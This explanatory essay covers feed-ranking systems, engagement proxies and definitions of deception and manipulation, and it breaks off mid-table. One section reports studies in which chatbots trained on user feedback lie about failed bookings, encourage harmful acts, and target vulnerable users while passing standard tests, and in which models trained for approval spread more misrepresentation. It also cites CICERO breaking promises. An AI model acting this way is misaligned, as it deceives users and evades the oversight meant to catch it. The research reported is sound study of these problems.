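# Harms from curation systems that work as intended, and what can be done about them

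## How curation systems choose what people see

A curation system is software that selects, orders or condenses information for people. Social media feeds and search engines are familiar examples. AI assistants are also curation systems, because when they answer a question they leave out most of the material they could have used. These systems determine much of what people read and watch. They can mislead or harm people even when every item is accurate, nobody intends to deceive, and the software works as designed.

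Some selection is unavoidable because people cannot read everything that is posted. Twitter (now X) reported roughly 500 million posts a day in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). Reading one day's posts at one second each would take almost sixteen years. Following only a few accounts does not remove the problem. In a guide to these systems for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites Instagram's report that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their own feeds. The order of the posts therefore determined which ones people saw.

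Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both found customers who had bought or watched the same things and suggested to each what the others had chosen. Social media platforms adopted recommenders later. Until 2016, Twitter users saw more or less whatever the accounts they followed had posted or retweeted.

### From candidates to a feed

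X is unusually well documented because the company published parts of its code in 2023, 2025 and August 2026. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) worked through about 615,000 lines of the 2025 version, starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back to the component that made it.

When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers and are found using models of what people are interested in and whom they interact with. Scoring every post on the platform for every user would take far too long, so a fast, rough method picks plausible posts and a slower, more careful one scores only those. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that safety systems have flagged.

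For each remaining candidate, a machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. Narayanan explains that the estimate is based on how similar users have reacted to similar posts, with similarity determined mainly by past behaviour. One common method represents users and posts as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a shorter distance means a better match. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

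Even so, the guesses about any one person are poor. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks recommenders are accurate in the aggregate, where they are good at finding posts that will do well with many people and at matching niche material to the few who want it.

The software next combines each post's probabilities into one score, sorts the posts from highest to lowest, and then adjusts the ranking. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), an article for a Russian security news site, describes two of these adjustments in the August 2026 code. Each further post by the same author loses part of its score but always keeps at least a quarter, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of theirs. Another step spaces out similar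 posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog walk-through based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, describes how the system narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 selected posts and shows 35 on the screen. The platform inserts advertisements among them.

Then the user scrolls, and the software logs what happens, including which posts the user likes and which they ignore. Engineers use these logs to train the next version of the prediction models. This is difficult because people pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed. A like on the first post reflects both the user's taste and the post's position, and the system has to separate the two.

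### The score

At its core the ranking is a short piece of arithmetic:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)**

The model learns the probabilities from data, and people at the company set the weights. Twitter published its weights in spring 2023, the first time a major platform had released such a formula, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The list below shows the ten actions and their weights as of 5 April 2023. It follows Ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023), a marketing blog that appears to have copied them from Twitter's documentation. This is a weak source, but *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study of X, uses the same published figures for likes, retweets and replies.

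| Predicted action by the user | Weight |
|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 |
| Retweets it | 1 |
| Replies to it | 13.5 |
| Replies, and the post's author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies to a post | 11 |
| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
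| Asks to see less of this, or mutes or blocks the author | −74 |
| Reports the post | −369 |

Changing the weights can change which post ranks first, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like from a certain user and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, post A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and post B scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so A ranks first. If the weight of a reply is raised to 10, post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and post B scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so B ranks first. B ranks above A whenever a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes.

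One number changed between the two rankings, and that changed what the user saw first. The predictions stayed the same, and nobody edited a post, added anything false or broke a rule. In both cases the system is faithfully optimised, meaning that it pursues the goal it has without malfunction or sabotage.

The weights in the second ranking are realistic. In 2023, X counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. According to Antipov, the configuration that X published on 13 August 2026 gives a reply a weight of 5 and a like 0.5, the same 10-to-1 ratio as in the example. It gives a repost 1, copying a link to the post 20, and reporting the post −234.

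The weights multiply the *chance* that this viewer will report the post, and the formula doesn't count the reports or likes a post has already received. Many readers misread these figures as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score. With the August 2026 weights, post B scores 0.27 and post A scores 0.10. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user would report B, which is unusually high, B's score would drop to 0.036, well below A's.

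Narayanan explains that platforms often adjust such weights, so they store them apart from the code. A post by CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, quotes an analysis from 31 March 2023, the day of the release, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Five days later, the figure in the list was 13.5. Twitter seems to have halved it in between, and Narayanan mentions that the company had already updated the file once.

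### Item, source and selection

Suppose post A is a photograph of a town's new library and post B is an accurate account of a quarrel at the town council. With equal weights the library ranks first, and with a heavy weight on replies the quarrel does. Someone who spends a year reading the feed that favors replies may come to think of the town as an angry place, even though everything they read about it was true.

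The item, the source or the selection can be wrong here. The *item* is wrong if the quarrel never happened. The *source* is wrong if the account that posted it only pretends to belong to a local reporter, or belongs to a councillor's rival who doesn't disclose it. The *selection* is wrong if the posts on the screen give a poor idea of the posts that exist. A reader can look into the first two by examining the post and its author. Examining post B, however carefully, won't help with the selection, because the post's place depends on the candidates that lost and the weights used to rank them.

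The code X has released shows only part of how its system works. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the 2025 release, and the components that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. The 2026 release also included the weights. However, Kumari (2026) reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules because, it said, spammers would exploit them.

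### What the system aims at

A system's *objective* is the quantity it is built to maximize. For a feed of this type, that is the weighted score. Other platforms calculate the score differently. YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects the user to watch. In 2018, Facebook adopted a score for "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, reshares and similar responses, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.

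All of these are versions of *engagement*, the recorded behaviour of users, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The company decides which behaviours count. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021), which describes Twitter data for a research competition, lists four: like, reply, retweet and quote. The 2023 formula had ten. It did not count merely pausing on a post while scrolling, and Narayanan welcomed that because people pause at things they would never choose to see. On JOPR's reading of the 2026 code, each second a user is expected to pause on a post adds a little to its score.

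Companies presumably care about revenue and about users who are glad to come back, but according to Narayanan, they aim at clicks and replies because these are easier to measure. Nobody can measure how showing one post to one person affects whether that person still uses the service next year, whereas the company knows at once, for every post, whether the person clicked. Engagement is thus a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for something harder to measure, and it can diverge from what people value.

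### Compared with what?

*Amplification* is the extra exposure a ranking system gives an item compared with some baseline, so the term means little unless the baseline is specified. Researchers usually use a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. This is a sensible baseline because users are familiar with it, platforms can switch it on, and it doesn't rely on predictions.

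A chronological feed has biases of its own. It favours accounts that post often, so one that posts twenty times a day takes twenty times as many places in its followers' feeds as one that posts once. It also favours whoever posted just before the user opened the app, so the same person can see quite different posts at breakfast and at midnight. And it depends on whom the user chose to follow and, on platforms where people can reshare posts, on what their friends chose to pass on. If a ranked feed shows fewer posts from a busy news outlet than a chronological one does, that comparison alone doesn't show whether the ranking suppressed the outlet or removed an advantage it gained by posting every ten minutes.

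### What recommendation is good for

The best recent measurement of the benefits comes from video streaming. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million Netflix users in the United States, who could choose from about 7,000 films and series. They used the model to simulate what those people would have watched under cruder recommenders. Here too the size of the effect depended on the baseline. Engagement fell by 4% with matrix factorisation, which Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12% when everybody was shown the most popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations. Matrix factorisation and the popularity list also narrowed the range of titles that people watched.

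To find out why recommended titles do so well, the researchers also compared users to whom Netflix recommended a title with average users to whom it did not. About 51% of the gap in viewing arose because the first group was already more inclined to watch that title. About 7% came from putting the title on the screen, which would have raised anyone's chance of watching it. The remaining 42% came from targeting, meaning that a recommendation had a larger effect on the people the system had picked than it would have had on others. Titles of middling popularity, which suit a sizeable group but not everybody, gained most. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the system is useful, since a popularity list would rank such titles low and a viewer searching by hand might never find them.

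These results are simulated, and they assume that differences in what the system recommended to users it had the same information about were effectively random. The team tested the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed some users more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

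Zielnicki and colleagues list other studies with similar results, including work on Google News, YouTube, Spotify and the furniture shop Wayfair, in which people consumed more with personal recommendations than with an impersonal alternative. Twitter's engineers reported on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine-learning toolkit, that users were more satisfied with a ranked timeline, according to the company's surveys and usage data. Twitter was assessing its own product, but its claim is at least partly about what people said they liked, whereas the Netflix figures count viewing. The Netflix researchers declined to put a precise value on what the recommendations were worth to viewers.

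## Deception, negligence and harm without intent

A feed can give people false beliefs about their town, just as a liar can. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what else must be true for the feed to count as deceptive. The disagreement matters in practice because the usual responses to lying are to expose the lie and discredit the liar, and a feed that works as intended may involve neither a lie nor a liar.

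### What disinformation is

Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan set out a widely used classification in *Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for the Council of Europe. They call false information *misinformation* if the people who share it mean no harm, and *disinformation* if they do. Genuine information that people use to do harm, such as a leaked private email, is *malinformation*. The town feed fits none of these categories, because its posts are true and nobody means any harm by them.

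Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. It doesn't have to be false, because a true statement can also mislead. Information is misleading if it is likely to create false beliefs, whether or not anyone falls for it. The requirement that it have the function of misleading excludes accidents, such as the Chicago Tribune's 1948 report that Thomas Dewey had beaten Harry Truman. The report misled many readers, but the editors believed it and gained nothing from the error.

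Something can have a function without anyone intending it. MediaWell's *Defining Disinformation* explains that Fallis allows functions to come from evolution as well as from a designer. The philosopher Brian Skyrms also leaves intent out of his account of deception, and looks at whether the sender of a signal benefits while the receiver is harmed. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive AI, likewise takes its definition of deception from signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals.

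This matters for software that learns. If training preserves a behaviour because it succeeded by misleading people, the behaviour has arguably acquired the function of misleading, even though no engineer wanted it. In the town feed, by contrast, people reply to the council quarrel because it is a quarrel, and the platform gains nothing extra from their mistaken idea of the town.

Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, considers even this too narrow. She counts as disinformation any communicated content that tends, in normal conditions, to create or increase ignorance. One of her examples is a trusted village journalist who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement. He truthfully reports that some scientists dissent on climate change and vaccines, and the villagers then hesitate to believe the experts. The town feed closely resembles this journalist, who tells no lie and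 has no wish to mislead.

As worded, however, her definition also seems to cover the Tribune's honest mistake. Fallis wanted to keep lies and mistakes apart because the signs of a lie differ from the signs of an error. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) are still trying to combine the two accounts.

### Which accounts make a feed deceptive

A second example helps to distinguish the accounts. Suppose a feed promotes a post headed "Library to close", which links to an article about a one-day closure for repairs. People click because they think the town is losing its library. The clicks raise the post's predicted score for similar users, so the feed shows it to more of them.

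In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. They deliberately don't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Their best-known example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and tried to make honest. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England.

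An engagement ranker pursues something other than the truth, but whether it deceives depends on how deception is defined. Park and colleagues require in one place only that false beliefs arise *in the pursuit of* another outcome, and in another place that they be *a means to* it. The town feed meets the looser definition if it regularly leaves people with a false picture, but it doesn't meet the stricter one, because the false picture doesn't produce the replies. The library headline meets both if the feed regularly promotes such headlines.

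A more exact definition appears in Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, who restate earlier work by Ward and others. A system deceives someone about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. the system intentionally causes the person's decision
2. the person falsely believes the claim
3. the system does not believe it

They define belief and intention entirely by behaviour. Someone believes a claim if they act as though it were true and would have acted differently if they had seen that it was false. A system intends an outcome if it would be content to act differently were that outcome guaranteed.

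The paper's example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and its opponent wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits it, which for a weak army is retreating. A weak army that retreats is attacked and gets 1 point. If it defends, it looks strong, avoids attack and gets 2. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak army would get 3 points by retreating. It therefore defends only to prevent the attack, and this counts as deception.

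All three conditions seem to hold for the library headline. The ranker selects the post to get a click, and any other post would do if the click were guaranteed. The readers wouldn't have clicked had they known about the repairs. The ranker has no belief about the library, since its data contain nothing about it. The town feed fails the second condition, because people would have opened the quarrel even if they had known the town was peaceful.

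The third condition is suspiciously easy to meet, however, because any system that knows nothing about a subject meets it. Sahbane and colleagues start from the ordinary idea that a deceiver intends the false belief itself. The ranker does not intend it, so their formal version is broader than the idea behind it.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat deception as one kind of manipulation. They don't offer a single definition, but identify four criteria that a definition might use:

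- **Incentive.** Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training. A system that maximises the sum of future clicks has an incentive to change its users so that later clicks come more easily. One that looks only at the next click has less scope, although it can still favour clickbait.
- **Intent.** One can understand the system as planning how its behaviour affects its objective. A ranker compares posts by expected engagement, which is planning of a thin sort, but it need not represent anyone's beliefs.
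- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence them. Most feeds probably meet this criterion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that it is an imperfect test, since guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden.
- **Harm.** The person would have been better off otherwise. This requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline is as disputed here as it is for amplification.

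Intent is the hardest of the four to measure, but without it the definition would also cover a system that did something manipulative once, by chance.

The philosopher Michael Klenk's account makes manipulation much easier to establish. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), he argues that manipulators aim to affect someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to that person. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher Marcia Baron holds a similar view, on which an aim plus recklessness about the means is enough. An engagement score doesn't measure whether a post gives anyone a good reason to do anything, so a feed that maximises it is manipulative almost by construction on Klenk's view. This is true even if the feed shows only pleasant photographs of libraries, which makes the word less useful for identifying harm.

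The table shows how the accounts apply to the two examples.

| Account | Town feed | Library headline |
|---|---|---|
| Fallis (disinformation) | No | Yes, if the writer meant to mislead or misleading is why the headline survived |
| Simion (disinformation) | Probably | Yes |
| Park and colleagues (deception) | Only on the looser wording | Yes, if it happens regularly |
| Sahbane and colleagues (deception) | No | Yes on the formal definition |
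| Carroll and colleagues (manipulation) | Meets some criteria, with intent doubtful | Stronger case, with intent still doubtful |
| Klenk (manipulation) | Yes | Yes |

In the stricter accounts, deception depends on whether the false belief caused the click. An experiment can answer that question, which makes it better for sorting cases than the question of whether software can have intentions.

### Accident, misuse and structure

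Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that AI policy analysts usually sorted risks into *misuse*, where people use AI unethically, and *accidents*, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They added *structure*, meaning the way technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains worked as their builders intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and on one debated reading this helped to cause the war.

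Some apparent accidents also have structural causes. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her early enough to stop, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals.

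Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a risk would stay about the same if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would, the cause is structural. By this test, the harm from the town feed is structural only to the extent that lowering the weight on replies would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The harm may seem structural because it involves neither misuse nor a malfunction, but a single company chose that weight and could lower it at any time.

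The category is therefore easy to overuse. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that it overlaps with the other two and has vague boundaries. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no one in particular was at fault. Another commenter places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse.

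### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook announced its switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted people to spend less time passively consuming posts and more time in touch with friends and family, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

The Wall Street Journal described the weights in September 2021, using documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment earned 30. The Journal also reported a less public motive, a decline in comments and other interactions.

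According to the leaked memos, the company's own researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and toxic posts were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had shifted towards negative messages because those now spread further. Staff proposed removing the extra weight given to posts that were predicted to set off long chains of resharing. Facebook did this for some civic and health content, but according to a 2020 memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it widely if it materially reduced meaningful interactions.

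Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that these had been growing in some countries for decades before social media. One of its senior engineers said that people will find ways to exploit anything a company optimises for, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. In August 2021 the company announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts.

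Facebook has a fair point about causes, because the memos are good evidence of what the company had heard but much weaker evidence of how far the change altered anyone's politics. In January 2018, Facebook could plausibly say that it was trying to improve people's lives with an imperfect proxy. But the memos show that by 2020 it had specific warnings and a specific remedy, and was weighing that remedy against the proxy.

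### Outsiders who exploit an honest ranker

Suppose the councillor's rival runs several fake accounts and has them argue under every post about the quarrel. The ranker correctly predicts that these posts will attract replies and shows them to more people. Here somebody does intend to deceive, and does so through the feed. Similarly, Fallis says that libraries can unwittingly spread disinformation when their collections include propaganda.

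In 2021 the journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that an internal Facebook study from 2019 had found that troll farms were reaching 140 million Americans a month. Three-quarters of those people had never followed any of the pages; Facebook's own system had shown them the posts.

The troll farms are responsible for the deception, but the ranking system gave them their reach, so removing one farm leaves the same opportunity for the next. A platform cannot simply publish everything and let outsiders look for weaknesses, because that could also help people game the system. Carroll and colleagues note that companies keep recommenders secret partly for this reason, and X gave the same reason for withholding part of its code in 2026. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to establish that a recommender manipulates people.

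### Systems that learn to deceive

In the third kind of case, software produces the falsehoods itself because falsehoods score well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

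The researchers built four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel booking, advice about risky actions and political questions. In the booking setting, the chatbot used a tool that returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

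The most worrying result came when the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and give them bad advice, while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

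Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying to subtler discouragement. The same harms appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

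All the users were simulated, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that realism matters less given the 2% result, since a few real users who reward bad replies would be enough. That is plausible, but they have not tested it with real users.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced individual approval with competition. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred and, in a variant called text feedback, also on the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content.

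The table gives results for text feedback. "Gain" is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained self rose above 50%.

| Task and problem | Model | Gain (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
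| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Errors like this appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The paper's summary overstates the results. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the same task, Llama's disinformation fell. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

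When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits rather than by biography, election disinformation did not change on average, but misrepresentation in sales still rose, as did populist rhetoric. They also showed 925 pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to humans, though the falsehoods may not have caused it.

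These systems meet the stricter definitions of deception more clearly than a feed does. The booking chatbot received the error message in its input, and the user's false belief earned it the thumbs up. The developer need not have wanted any of this, and the training worked as designed, so a system can deceive without anyone intending it to. The falsehood is also in the item itself, so a user can in principle find it by checking the booking with the airline, whereas a reader of the town feed has no comparable check.

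### Whether a lack of intent excuses the firm

A company might object that it can't be to blame for harm it never intended. It could argue that its engineers wanted people to have better conversations, that the software has no intentions, and that every ranking is bad for somebody. If harm alone were enough for blame, a company that ran a chronological feed would be to blame too.

The objection works against a charge of lying, but people can also be responsible for harm they don't intend. A driver who sets off after being told that the brakes are failing is responsible for a resulting crash, even without meaning to hit anyone. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute intention to an AI system, including through its designers' aims, and adds that one can instead ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers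 remain responsible even if we attribute intent to their system. How courts treat this is a separate matter, but the moral argument requires only three premises: the firm knew or should have known of the harm, could have reduced it at a reasonable cost, and did not.

Each premise is disputable. A memo from worried staff does not prove harm, and staff at a large company will write such memos about almost everything. A reasonable cost is also hard to define when the benefits and harms fall on different people. The harm to each user may be tiny. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who keeps scrolling and doesn't get the laundry done, but over time such losses can add up to years.

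A standard based on knowledge also puts firms that study their own effects at a disadvantage. Critics could quote leaked warnings from Facebook's research, but a company that had done no research would have had none to leak. This is a good reason for the standard to include what a firm *should* have known. It is reasonable to expect a platform with hundreds of millions of users to look for side effects after it changes what they all see.

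### Sorting cases

Four questions sort most cases.

1. **Did somebody set out to mislead?** If so, it is deception or misuse, and the remedy starts with that person. If a ranker gave them their audience, question 4 applies to the platform as well.
2. **Did the false belief produce the click, purchase or approval?** If people would have acted differently had they known the truth, and the system learned from what they did, it has learned to deceive, whatever its makers wanted. The false or misleading item is there for someone to check.
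3. **Does the false impression appear only when one looks at many items together?** If so, the problem lies in the selection, and checking each item will not reveal it.
4. **Who could have reduced the harm, and what did they know?** If one firm could have done so at a reasonable cost and had been warned, it was at least negligent. If competitors would have cancelled out the benefit, the problem is largely structural and needs a rule that binds all of them.

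Researchers can often answer the second question by experiment, for instance by correcting a headline and seeing whether clicks fall. Answering the fourth usually requires internal documents, and in Facebook's case the public saw them only because an employee took copies.

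## Why engagement is a poor measure of what people value

A system that promotes whatever people click on relies on *revealed preference*, meaning what a person's behaviour suggests they want. *Stated preferences* are what people say they want when asked. The two agree often enough to make engagement useful. But a ranking system picks the highest-scoring posts from many candidates, and a proxy such as engagement is most likely to mislead when scores are high.

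### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his remark to exam results, hospital waiting times and clicks. They usually shorten it to say that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that covers several problems, and David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in 2018. First, a score may be part value and part noise, so the top scorers are partly lucky. Second, a measure may track value in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Someone who watches one more video a day may be having a better time, but someone who watches for nine hours probably isn't. Third, raising the measure may not raise what it stood for, as when a platform prompts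 people to comment and gets comments without any friendship behind them. Fourth, people who know the measure can game it, as the troll farms on Facebook did.

If the noise in a score is also harmful, choosing the top scorers can be worse than choosing at random.

### A worked example

Give every post two qualities. V is its worth to the reader, and R is its reactive pull, meaning its power to provoke a response whether or not the reader is glad of it. Across all posts, both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are independent, so knowing how provocative a post is tells you nothing about how worthwhile it is. Now let

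**engagement E = V + 2R**

**welfare W = V − R**

Readers respond to a post's worth, which leaves them better off, but they respond twice as strongly to its pull, which leaves them worse off. On average, a post picked at random leaves them neither better nor worse off.

Suppose the ranker finds a post with E = 5, a score that about one post in 80 reaches. On average, the score divides between worth and pull in proportion to how much each contributes to the variance of E. V contributes 1 and 2R contributes 4, so a fifth of the score comes from worth and four-fifths from pull. The expected value of V is therefore 1 and that of R is 2, which makes the expected value of W 1 − 2 = −1, worse for the reader than a random post's average of 0.

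This is an average, and about 23% of posts with E = 5 still leave the reader better off. The ranker can't identify them because E is its only input.

In general, a post with engagement E has expected welfare −E/5, so anything that helps the ranker find posts with higher engagement lowers expected welfare further. A real ranker has to predict engagement before it shows a post. Suppose it chooses the post with the highest predicted engagement out of 100, and its prediction errors are independent of worth and pull.

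| Correlation of predicted with actual engagement | Expected engagement of the chosen post | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | −1.1 |

The system improves with every row, as the engineers measure it. Real recommenders guess poorly about individuals, and in this imaginary world poor guesses would protect people.

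The result depends on pull being harmful. If W = V − cR, where c is the harm done by a unit of pull, the expected welfare of a post with E = 5 is 1 − 2c. At c = 0.5 the ranker does no better or worse than chance. At c = 0, when pull is harmless, the reader gains 1, and if people enjoy being provoked the gain is larger. Even when pull is harmless, choosing posts for their worth alone would do better, because an equally rare post chosen that way would have V of about 2.2. In the original version, where c = 1, higher engagement means lower expected welfare even if worth and pull are correlated, unless they match perfectly.

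The arithmetic shows that a feed optimised for engagement can make people worse off even when it works as intended. Whether real feeds do so depends on how much an item's pull harms real readers.

### Users in two minds

Engagement may be a poor measure of what people value when their own wants conflict. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would move it. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

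The host means well, and the researchers assume that the platform does too. It wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do. Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats the wishes of system 2 as what the person really wants. The user sees items one after another, under these assumptions:

- Each item has an average value *v* to system 2 until it has had enough. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
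- Each item takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, at a cost of 1.
- With probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay.
- System 2 foresees all this, and it alone decides whether to open the app.

As an invented example, let *v* be 1.5 and *q* be 0.9. System 2 then gets value from ten items on average, each worth 0.5 more than the time it takes, for a total gain of 5. After that, system 1 keeps the user scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which takes time worth 1 and gives the user nothing.

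| *p* | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.85 | None, because a visit would cost more than it gives | 0 |

As the content becomes more compulsive, sessions grow longer and the user benefits less, until at a *p* of about 0.83 the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

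The platform could also have reached 14 items by offering things that system 2 wanted more of. With *p* at 0 and *q* at about 0.93, the average session is again 14 items, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. A company that ran an A/B test, showing each version to a random group of users, could not tell the two apart by session length alone.

The researchers don't claim that everything that appeals to impulse is bad for people. They compare some content to chips and some to salad, and they say a feature such as autoplay affects each differently. They suggest that platforms collect a small amount of other data to tell them apart. The model's most debatable step is treating system 2 as the true self.

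### What the objective leaves out

A user who feels no such conflict can still lose out, because the objective may omit things that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume that a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but that limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes and never changes, and the system optimizes it as far as possible.

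Their illustration is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designer tells the system to maximise only the first two. With invented starting values, and a minimum of 0 for each attribute, the feed goes through these stages:

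| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
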